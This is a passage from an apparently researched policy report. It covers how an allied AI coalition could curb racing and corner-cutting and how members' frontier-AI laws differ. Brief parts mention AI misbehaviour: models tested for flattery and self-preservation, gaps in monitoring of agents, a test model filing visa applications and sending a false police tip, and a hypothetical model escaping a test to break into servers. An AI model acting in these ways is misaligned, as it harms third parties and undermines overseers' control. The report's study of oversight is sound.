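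In the worked example, the rival would have to close more than 80% of the gap before the merger left everyone worse off. If forming the coalition also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, closing 60% would be enough. A modest Chinese response would not defeat the case for a coalition, but a large one combined with more hostility could.

MacAskill proposes limiting the hostility by offering benefits to countries that stay outside the project and stop training frontier models. They would get cheap, restricted access to its AI, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate the sovereignty of these countries. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join. China might reasonably doubt the promise, because the United States would hold most of the votes in the project.

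### An agreement that includes China

The alternative is to limit the race itself. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence too dangerous to build with current methods, published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs, restricting dangerous research and tracking AI chips to check compliance. If both sides kept to the same limit, neither would need a lead to be careful.

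Whether states would keep such an agreement depends on what they think they could gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so the agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

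The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the agreement would need real penalties. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a coalition and supporters of a treaty is about this value. People who expect a controllable superintelligence and a lasting advantage will set it high, while people who expect war or loss of control will set it low.

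Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about checking compliance. Satellites can spot very large data centres, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide more evidence. They acknowledge that checking would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually, so a cap might only delay it.

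Amodei is more doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh quote him saying in January 2026 that he would prefer that everyone pause, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Anthropic argues that talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. The models support this only in part. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is within certain sizes. For Roussel and colleagues, the most important variable is how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be, so convincing Beijing and Washington of the danger might help more than widening the gap.

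Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to a closed coalition even if it behaves well. Its inspectors could not inspect countries outside it, where some of the danger would lie, and those countries would have had no say in the rules. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections covered rivals as well as friends. He also admits that verification can fail politically, as it did in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons after a decade of negotiations. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. MacAskill worries that a UN-led project would be less feasible and could get stuck in the Security Council.

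Governments could form a coalition first, then use its chips and models as something to offer China in return for an agreement. But if the coalition first spends several years trying to get decisively ahead, China may no longer trust its offer. An agreement would also change oversight within the coalition. Members would have to show outsiders that they were keeping to the agreed limit, and a rival government would have the motive and the standing to object if they weren't.

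## Would labs and states inside the coalition still cut corners?

A common rival gives allies one shared interest, but they keep most of their separate ones. In the race model, allies who signed a treaty and kept racing each other were no safer than before, and the members of a real coalition would have plenty of reasons to keep racing. Each could gain speed or advantage by cutting corners, which means spending less on safety than it promised or than the group's interest requires.

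The labs want the same customers and investors, and they hire from the same small pool of researchers. In September 2026, Axios' *AI+* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic, both hoping for record share offerings, as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies.

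Governments also compete. Each wants investment, data centres and a national champion, and one that enforces the common rules strictly may lose the next data centre to a more lenient neighbour. A government can also take advantage of competition between labs. The Information's *AI Agenda* reported in March 2026 that current and former OpenAI employees were worried about the company's new agreement with the Pentagon, which seemed to accept at least some terms that Anthropic had rejected. That dispute concerned a military contract, not a training run, but a government could avoid a safety condition in the same way, by finding another supplier.

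### Safety work that partners cannot see

Suppose a coalition requires every lab to test a new model for four weeks before its own staff use it. The partners receive a report at the end, but they can't easily tell whether the testers looked hard for problems or ran the easy tests and stopped when the results looked good.

Say that skimping saves the lab $50 million, and the coalition fines anyone it catches $200 million. If the partners catch one case in ten, the expected fine is only $20 million, so the lab gains by skimping. To change that, they would have to catch more than one case in four, or raise the fine above $500 million. In general, and leaving aside any harm the lab itself would suffer, skimping pays when

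saving > chance of being caught × penalty.

A lab may also fall short without meaning to. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that it had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Partners who discovered such a gap would struggle to tell whether it came from haste, an honest mistake or a decision to save money, so a large fine would be hard to justify.

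### Free-riding on shared safety

Some safety work helps everyone, whoever pays for it. A better method for containing a model during training is an example, if its inventor shares it.

Suppose five members can each pay 10 for a piece of research of this kind, and each piece spares the coalition 30 in expected damage, or 6 per member. A member that considers only itself won't pay 10 to gain 6. If all five paid, each would be 20 better off. But a member that let the other four pay would be 24 better off, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others, and if they all do, none of the research happens.

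The result changes if one member has much more at stake. If half of the damage would fall on the United States, each piece of research would be worth 15 to it, and the country would fund the research even if no other member did. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) to explain why the largest members of NATO carried a disproportionate share of its costs. An AI coalition might end up with a similar arrangement, unfair but not especially dangerous, in which Washington funds most of the shared research and the allies underspend.

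The bigger difficulty is that a lab can share its research with competitors but can't make them share its delays. When a lab holds back a risky model for three months, everyone in the coalition is safer, but only that lab loses sales. A large member can't solve this by funding more research. It would have to compensate the lab or make the others wait too.

### The least careful member

For some dangers, total effort matters less than the weakest effort. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen maintains the stretch of sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is. Similarly, if five labs hold copies of the same model's weights, a thief needs to break into only the lab with the worst security.

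Accidents follow nearly the same pattern. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which four careful labs each have a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident per year, one careless lab has a 20% chance, and the accidents are independent.

| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Four labs at 1%, one at 20% | 23% |
| The four careful labs cut their own risk to zero | 20% |
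| The careless lab gets down to 1% | 5% |

Even if the careful labs eliminated their own risk, the total risk would hardly fall. They would reduce it far more by putting the same effort into making the fifth lab safer. The fifth lab's carelessness also gives them less reason to be careful, since in one year out of five the catastrophe happens whatever they do.

On Hirshleifer's island, nobody can free-ride on a neighbour's wall, because a low stretch floods its owner along with everyone else. Each citizen therefore has a reason to build as high as the others, as long as they expect the others to keep their walls up. A weak coalition member may likewise need money and reassurance more than punishment. This only works if that member fears catastrophe as much as the others do. A lab about to run out of money might reasonably worry more about a large risk of bankruptcy than a small risk of catastrophe.

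Forming a coalition can make a lab with poor security more dangerous. The damage from a breach is limited while the lab has only mediocre models. If its partners share their best weights or research with it, a thief can steal the coalition's best work from the lab that is easiest to breach.

Leading labs already worry about less careful competitors, or at least about less regulated ones. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies lobbied the Trump administration to apply its rules for frontier models to lagging competitors too, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The weakest-link argument supports this wider coverage. But a company that already spends heavily on compliance also gains when its competitors have to do the same, so the lobbying is poor evidence of the companies' motives.

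### Agreements between labs to test each other

Rival labs can evidently test each other's models when both want to, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done once. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that over the summer of 2025 each safety-tested the other's public models for misalignment and a tendency to make up facts. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the tests showed some flaws in both companies' models. The labs cooperated even though, as SQ Magazine notes, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking the terms of service.

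In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made testing each other's models a binding duty. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the deal, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, sets out the terms. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models for weaknesses and potential dangers, using the same interface as customers. Both promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it for unknown reasons.

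Ehsan suggests two ways competition might have discouraged signing. A competitor that tests a model learns where it breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy, a practice called distillation. Testing also creates a legal risk. Musk, who supports testing between rivals, has said that a lab's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag. These are plausible reasons for a lawyer to advise against signing, but neither company has confirmed them.

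The deal would have left out unreleased models anyway, so it would have done little to prevent containment failures like OpenAI's. In July 2026, Musk proposed a more useful version, in which leading labs would review each other's models before release and the government would step in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He also suggested that the labs hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Even this would miss a model that a lab used internally for months before deciding to release it.

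### The standards body and competition law

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The other two companies did not immediately comment. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing, so they were not just a quick response to it.

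The plan grew out of Hassabis's proposal for a body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) explains that the plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. That authority answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, whereas the three labs planned to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A body that the labs fund and control could share what it learns about dangerous behaviour, but it would struggle to punish one of its founders.

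Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has its own interests in this dispute, as does everyone else involved, but Gomez's question about who writes the rules would matter a great deal to Canada as a coalition member. If three American companies set the safety standard, an ally could not easily tell whether a costly requirement was meant to prevent accidents or to keep out its own national champion. It might then enforce the standard less strictly on that champion and feel justified in doing so.

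American competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for one.

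Lehane doesn't think the labs need a waiver to work together on safety, and he may be right about exchanging test results. An agreement to delay products is riskier, because customers could say it deprived them of something. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. The exemption would help the labs see more of each other's problems, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to delay products.

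### When states protect their own companies

Europe has already had a dispute of this kind. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They preferred codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American ones, had lobbied against strict rules.

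The three governments also made a serious argument that the Act was supposed to regulate risky uses of AI, and that rules for the underlying technology would hold back European companies without making those uses safer. But the timing and the national champions make it hard to believe that they acted only on principle.

They lost on the main point, because the deal negotiators reached in December 2023 included binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The three won some concessions, including lighter treatment for many open-source models, and all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024. The duties began to apply in August 2025.

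One reason for this outcome is the EU's voting rules. It takes at least four governments to block a law of this kind, so even three of the largest members could not do so alone. They also had to bargain with the European Parliament, which wanted binding rules. An AI coalition would have neither safeguard unless its founders created one. In MacAskill's plan the United States would hold a majority of the founders' votes, which would give the most power to the member with the most companies to protect.

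In the American case in 2026, labs asked for restraint and the president of the coalition's leading member opposed it. After Amodei called for slower development and several of his competitors agreed, President Trump belittled the idea and called fears of AI destroying humanity "a hoax", Claims Journal reports. He broke no promise, since the United States had made none. A coalition that relied on governments to restrain reckless companies would also need a way to restrain its own members when they acted recklessly.

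### What could make corner-cutting harder

A coalition can make skimping on safety less attractive by reducing what a lab saves, raising the chance that it gets caught, or raising the penalty. The usual proposals differ in which of these they affect.

Giving all the work to a single contractor mainly reduces what it gains by cutting corners. If no other lab in the coalition can take the contract, a month's delay does the contractor much less harm. The partners also have only one company to watch, but they lose the independent checks that other labs provide. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic could each test the other's models with its own methods, whereas a sole contractor would have no comparable lab to test its models. The coalition also could not credibly threaten to replace the only company able to build its models. If the contractor's safety methods had a blind spot, every model in the coalition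 would share it.

Shared equity would keep the labs separate but give each a stake in the others' success. Suppose two labs compete for a contract worth 100 in profit. If each owns 60% of itself and 40% of the other, the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. Winning is then worth only 20 more than losing, instead of 100 more, so each lab has much less reason to rush.

The only evidence so far is one discouraging case. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that the failed testing deal left it exposed to both. Sharing a large investor did not get the deal signed. A shared investor is a weaker tie than labs owning each other, and managers and staff mostly hold shares in their own company. More fundamentally, shared equity does nothing to reduce the desire to beat outsiders, and if everyone owns a share of everyone else, they all profit when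 the coalition as a whole goes too fast.

Joint audits raise the chance of detection. In the earlier example, a $200 million fine would deter skimping if auditors caught three cases in ten. The main objection is that the audited company usually controls what the auditor sees and publishes. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which relays a Reuters investigation from October 2026, says both companies sought power over what independent evaluators could publish. OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information, and Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators.

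Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. A coalition could send the full report to its member governments and publish a shorter one. The labs would then have to trust several governments with their secrets, including some with national champions of their own. Embedded evaluators could see more than visiting auditors, but the coalition would still have to decide who reads their findings.

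Liability raises the penalty, but only up to what a company can pay. If a lab with $500 billion in assets starts a training run that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab can expect to pay at most $500 million, or half a percent of that. Liability therefore works much better for ordinary accidents than for the catastrophes that most worry a coalition. Compulsory insurance would help a little, though no insurer could cover a $100 trillion loss either.

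Liability can also make labs less willing to look for problems. If a competitor's written warning would later help someone sue, a cautious lawyer may advise the company not to let the competitor test its models. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing between labs unstable, because a company that agrees to it creates a record that its competitors avoid. Making the tests compulsory for every member would remove the advantage of refusing. Even close allies find it difficult to agree on common liability rules. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

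Protecting whistleblowers takes few resources by comparison, and it could reveal skimping that partners can't see, because engineers know whether their team finished the tests. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, voiced similar fears days later. Both warnings were general, and neither reported a broken rule. A protected channel would let employees keep their jobs while reporting specific failures, which would help an overseer more.

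Secrecy is also the main obstacle to whistleblowing. A coalition that feared Chinese spying would classify much of its work, and an American engineer who told a Canadian or Dutch official about a failed test might be committing a crime. Protection under one member's law would not be enough, so the coalition would need an office that could receive classified reports from any member's staff and pass them to all the governments involved. The leading member would have to agree in advance not to prosecute people who used it. Share offerings would also discourage reporting, since an employee whose savings are in company stock has a good reason to keep quiet until after the sale.

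## How far apart are the allies' frontier AI rules?

A lab that skimped on safety testing could be breaking the law in one allied country but not in another. As of December 2026, the EU, South Korea and California have binding rules for frontier AI, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia rely mostly on voluntary cooperation. The US, which leads the coalition, has no binding national law on how developers build and test frontier models.

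### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes the widest duties and the largest fines. Once a general-purpose model's training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends.

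The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure the weights and hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and normally bring in independent evaluators. They have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and 10 days to report a death. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

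Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposed amendments did not remove the duties on the largest models.

The Act is weakest on models that stay inside the company. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission narrows this exclusion by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the code requires signatories to assess risks during development. But these duties depend on the developer eventually offering the model in Europe, so a model that an American lab kept purely for its own research would generally fall outside them.

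### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

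Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might not have to report that its model broke into another firm's servers if nobody was hurt.

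New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. In 2026 Illinois lawmakers passed a third bill, SB 315. It differs mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

### Washington's voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking ability rather than a FLOP threshold. A model that is very good at deceiving its overseers, or at helping someone make a biological weapon, could therefore fall below the order's threshold if it were only mediocre at hacking.

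A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars agencies from treating any of this as authority to require a licence or permit.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review would come after most of the training and much of the internal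 use.

The secrecy is a particular problem for allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that they do not know how Washington will carry out the policy. It is also unclear whether a foreign government could become one of the trusted partners with early access.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. This is plausible, since a company that wants federal contracts would hesitate to refuse a review. But an ally can't rely on informal pressure as it could on a law. The US government might apply that pressure to one company and not another, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had met any standard.

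The administration went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. Philadelphia police also received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. It also cited no statute. The demand covers more incidents than California's law, but a company that ignored it might not be breaking any law.

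These arrangements may soon change. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability" alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity. It has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would give labs less reason to hide problems, but a lab could also escape punishment for carelessness by reporting the incident.

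### South Korea, Japan and the rest

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's safety and rights. Developers of such models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

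Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no threshold and no penalties. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then offer guidance.

Britain has no frontier AI statute, although general laws such as data protection law still apply. Its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, which left a voluntary code from 2023. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails the government had proposed earlier.

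| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Before release | After release | Incident reports | Enforcer and largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk assessment, security | Continued risk management, updated documents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, summaries of internal-use risk | Transparency report due at release; must keep following the framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Attorney general; $1 million per violation |
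| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Published framework | Transparency report due at release; must keep following the framework | 72 hours | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| US federal | Classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No general safety duty | "Immediately", under the October demand | No named penalty |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP plus other conditions | Risk assessment and reduction | Same duties continue; labels on AI-generated content | Monitoring system; no fixed deadline | Science ministry; 30 million won |
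| Japan | None | Voluntary guidelines | Cooperation with government policy | Voluntary | No penalty |
| UK | None | Voluntary testing | General law | Voluntary | None specific to frontier AI |
| Canada and Australia | None | Voluntary guidance | General law | Voluntary | None specific to frontier AI |

### One model in every market

Suppose a Californian developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a closed model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its staff use the model for four months before it goes on sale in every allied state. The training compute is 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, but below the 10^27 FLOP at which MacAskill's joint project would require approval.

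The developer must notify the European Commission once it knows the training run will pass 10^25 FLOP. No other ally has a legal right to be told about the run. In the United States, the developer can ask federal officials whether the NSA's threshold covers the model, but it doesn't have to. California already requires the developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk.

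During the four months of internal use, the developer must give California a summary of the risks. If it has signed the EU's code, it should also be assessing the model by this stage. South Korea's law covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, but it is hard to apply to a model that no Korean can use yet. Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia have no right to any information about the model.

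Suppose that in the second month the model escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. The White House expects to be told immediately. California may not be entitled to a report, for the reasons above. If the developer has signed the EU code, it might have five days to report a serious breach, although it could argue that the model was not yet on the European market. If the servers were in Toronto, Canada's privacy or criminal law might apply, but no frontier AI law would entitle the Canadian government to learn how the model escaped.

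The rules a developer faces at launch vary by jurisdiction. The EU requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, plus a model report if the company has signed the code. California requires a transparency report, and New York will too if the launch comes after 1 January. South Korea requires the results of the risk assessment, labels on AI-generated content and, if the company's business there is large enough, a local representative. At the US federal level, the developer decides whether to offer the model for review before trusted partners get it. British officials can ask to test it. Japan, Canada and Australia rely on guidelines and on general privacy and consumer protection laws.

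The fines also differ widely. In the earlier example, a lab saved $50 million by skimping on tests. The EU could fine that lab up to $600 million, so skimping would lose money on average if the chance of paying the maximum were above one in twelve. California would have to prove more than 50 separate violations to wipe out the savings. The Korean fine is too small to affect the decision, although a public order to correct the problem might embarrass the lab.

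### Which differences matter

Many of the differences are superficial. A company could write one long safety report and rearrange it for the EU, California and South Korea. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers some smaller models that the others' 10^26 threshold doesn't, but a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds both. Reporting deadlines matter a little more, because an escaped model could do a great deal in the 15 days California allows. Still, governments could agree on a 72-hour deadline without changing the rest of their laws.

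Binding duties would be much harder to reconcile with voluntary ones. If a developer withholds a test result, the European Commission can demand it and impose a fine, while Britain's AI Security Institute can only ask again. The two regimes might produce similar reports for years while companies cooperate, then diverge as soon as a report threatens to delay an important model.

The allies' rules also differ on internal use. California's quarterly summaries cover models used only inside the company, whereas European duties mostly depend on a model reaching the market. A company could therefore reduce its obligations in Europe by delaying a launch there, even if its staff used the model every day.

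The laws also judge safety by different standards. California mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a modest framework can comply easily. The European Commission can decide that the precautions themselves are inadequate. The two regulators could therefore examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. An ally that accepted a Californian finding of compliance would be accepting the level of risk the company chose.

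### Should federal rules override state laws?

Because federal oversight is voluntary, nearly all binding frontier AI law in the United States is state law. Congress could displace it by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

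In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a narrower version. Their draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In exchange, large developers would have faced federal safety duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support pre-emption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability had helped persuade her.

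Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the idea a "generational mistake". He said it would make the current minimum a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers while Congress stalled. Trahan's office replied that federal officials could run transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules better, and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. Companies would also follow one set of rules instead of several.

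The pair introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out rules for models above 10^26 FLOP that get stricter with the developer's size:

- All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo annual audits.
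- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

The imaginary developer would probably be in the top group. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give it 72 hours to report an incident and require regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The outside organisation would assess internal models as well as those on sale, and report at least every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 50-day breach could cost as much as the lab saved by skimping. The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against dangerous models.

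In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, and their protections for children. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue to enforce the federal duties.

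The bill is stricter than SB 53 on most points, so the complaint that it would immediately weaken protection is not very convincing. The concern about the future is stronger, because the bill would let a federal official raise the compute threshold, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. If better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models with 10^25 FLOP, the official might be unable to cover them, and states could no longer impose these duties. Congress would then have to act, and it has passed no frontier AI laws, while three states have.

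Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would override state laws only where they are weaker than the federal rules and keep those that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No bill text has followed. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill to set minimum federal standards and would reject one that barred states from setting stricter ones. Senate negotiators have been working on another version, which would override state laws but create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

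The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. The allies have a stake in what replaces it, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. The Canadian or Japanese government can exchange information with Californian officials, but would need the US federal government's agreement to make the duties in SB 53 part of a binding deal. The federal government is still deciding whether to keep those duties.

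## How could allies bring their safety requirements into line?

Allied governments could align their frontier AI rules by adopting one common rulebook, accepting each other's approvals, agreeing on how to test models while keeping different laws, or relying on developers to follow the strictest law everywhere. The choice affects who gives up power and how quickly the rules can adapt to new models.

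### One common rulebook

Allies could create a common rulebook by negotiating a single text, making it binding at home and appointing a body to interpret it. The EU has done this on a smaller scale, with one AI Act for all 27 members. Every country that joined would give up the right to write its own frontier AI law. The United States would give up the most, since the rules would apply mainly to American companies.

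The method is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its duties on general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025. A coalition that took as long would finish its rules several model generations too late.

Negotiators could save time by putting the duties in the treaty and leaving the numerical limits to a vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. A coalition could lower a FLOP threshold in the same way, but Washington would have to accept that its allies could outvote it on rules for its own companies.

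Members may also apply a common text very differently. Since 1988, banking supervisors from the major economies have agreed on minimum standards called the Basel accords. The central rule sets how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders, based on how risky its assets are. Each country writes its own version, and the Basel Committee, which sets the standards, can't force anyone to comply. In 2014 the committee's reviewers graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept some of the exceptions they had criticised. American regulators exempted many mid-sized banks from a rule on holding enough cash and easily sold assets, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

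The accords also let large banks estimate how risky their own loans are. In 2013 the committee found that, for the same loans, some banks' methods could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. An AI lab that graded its own model under a common standard would have at least as much room for interpretation, because it is harder to agree on whether a model is deceptive than on whether a loan has defaulted.

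### Mutual recognition

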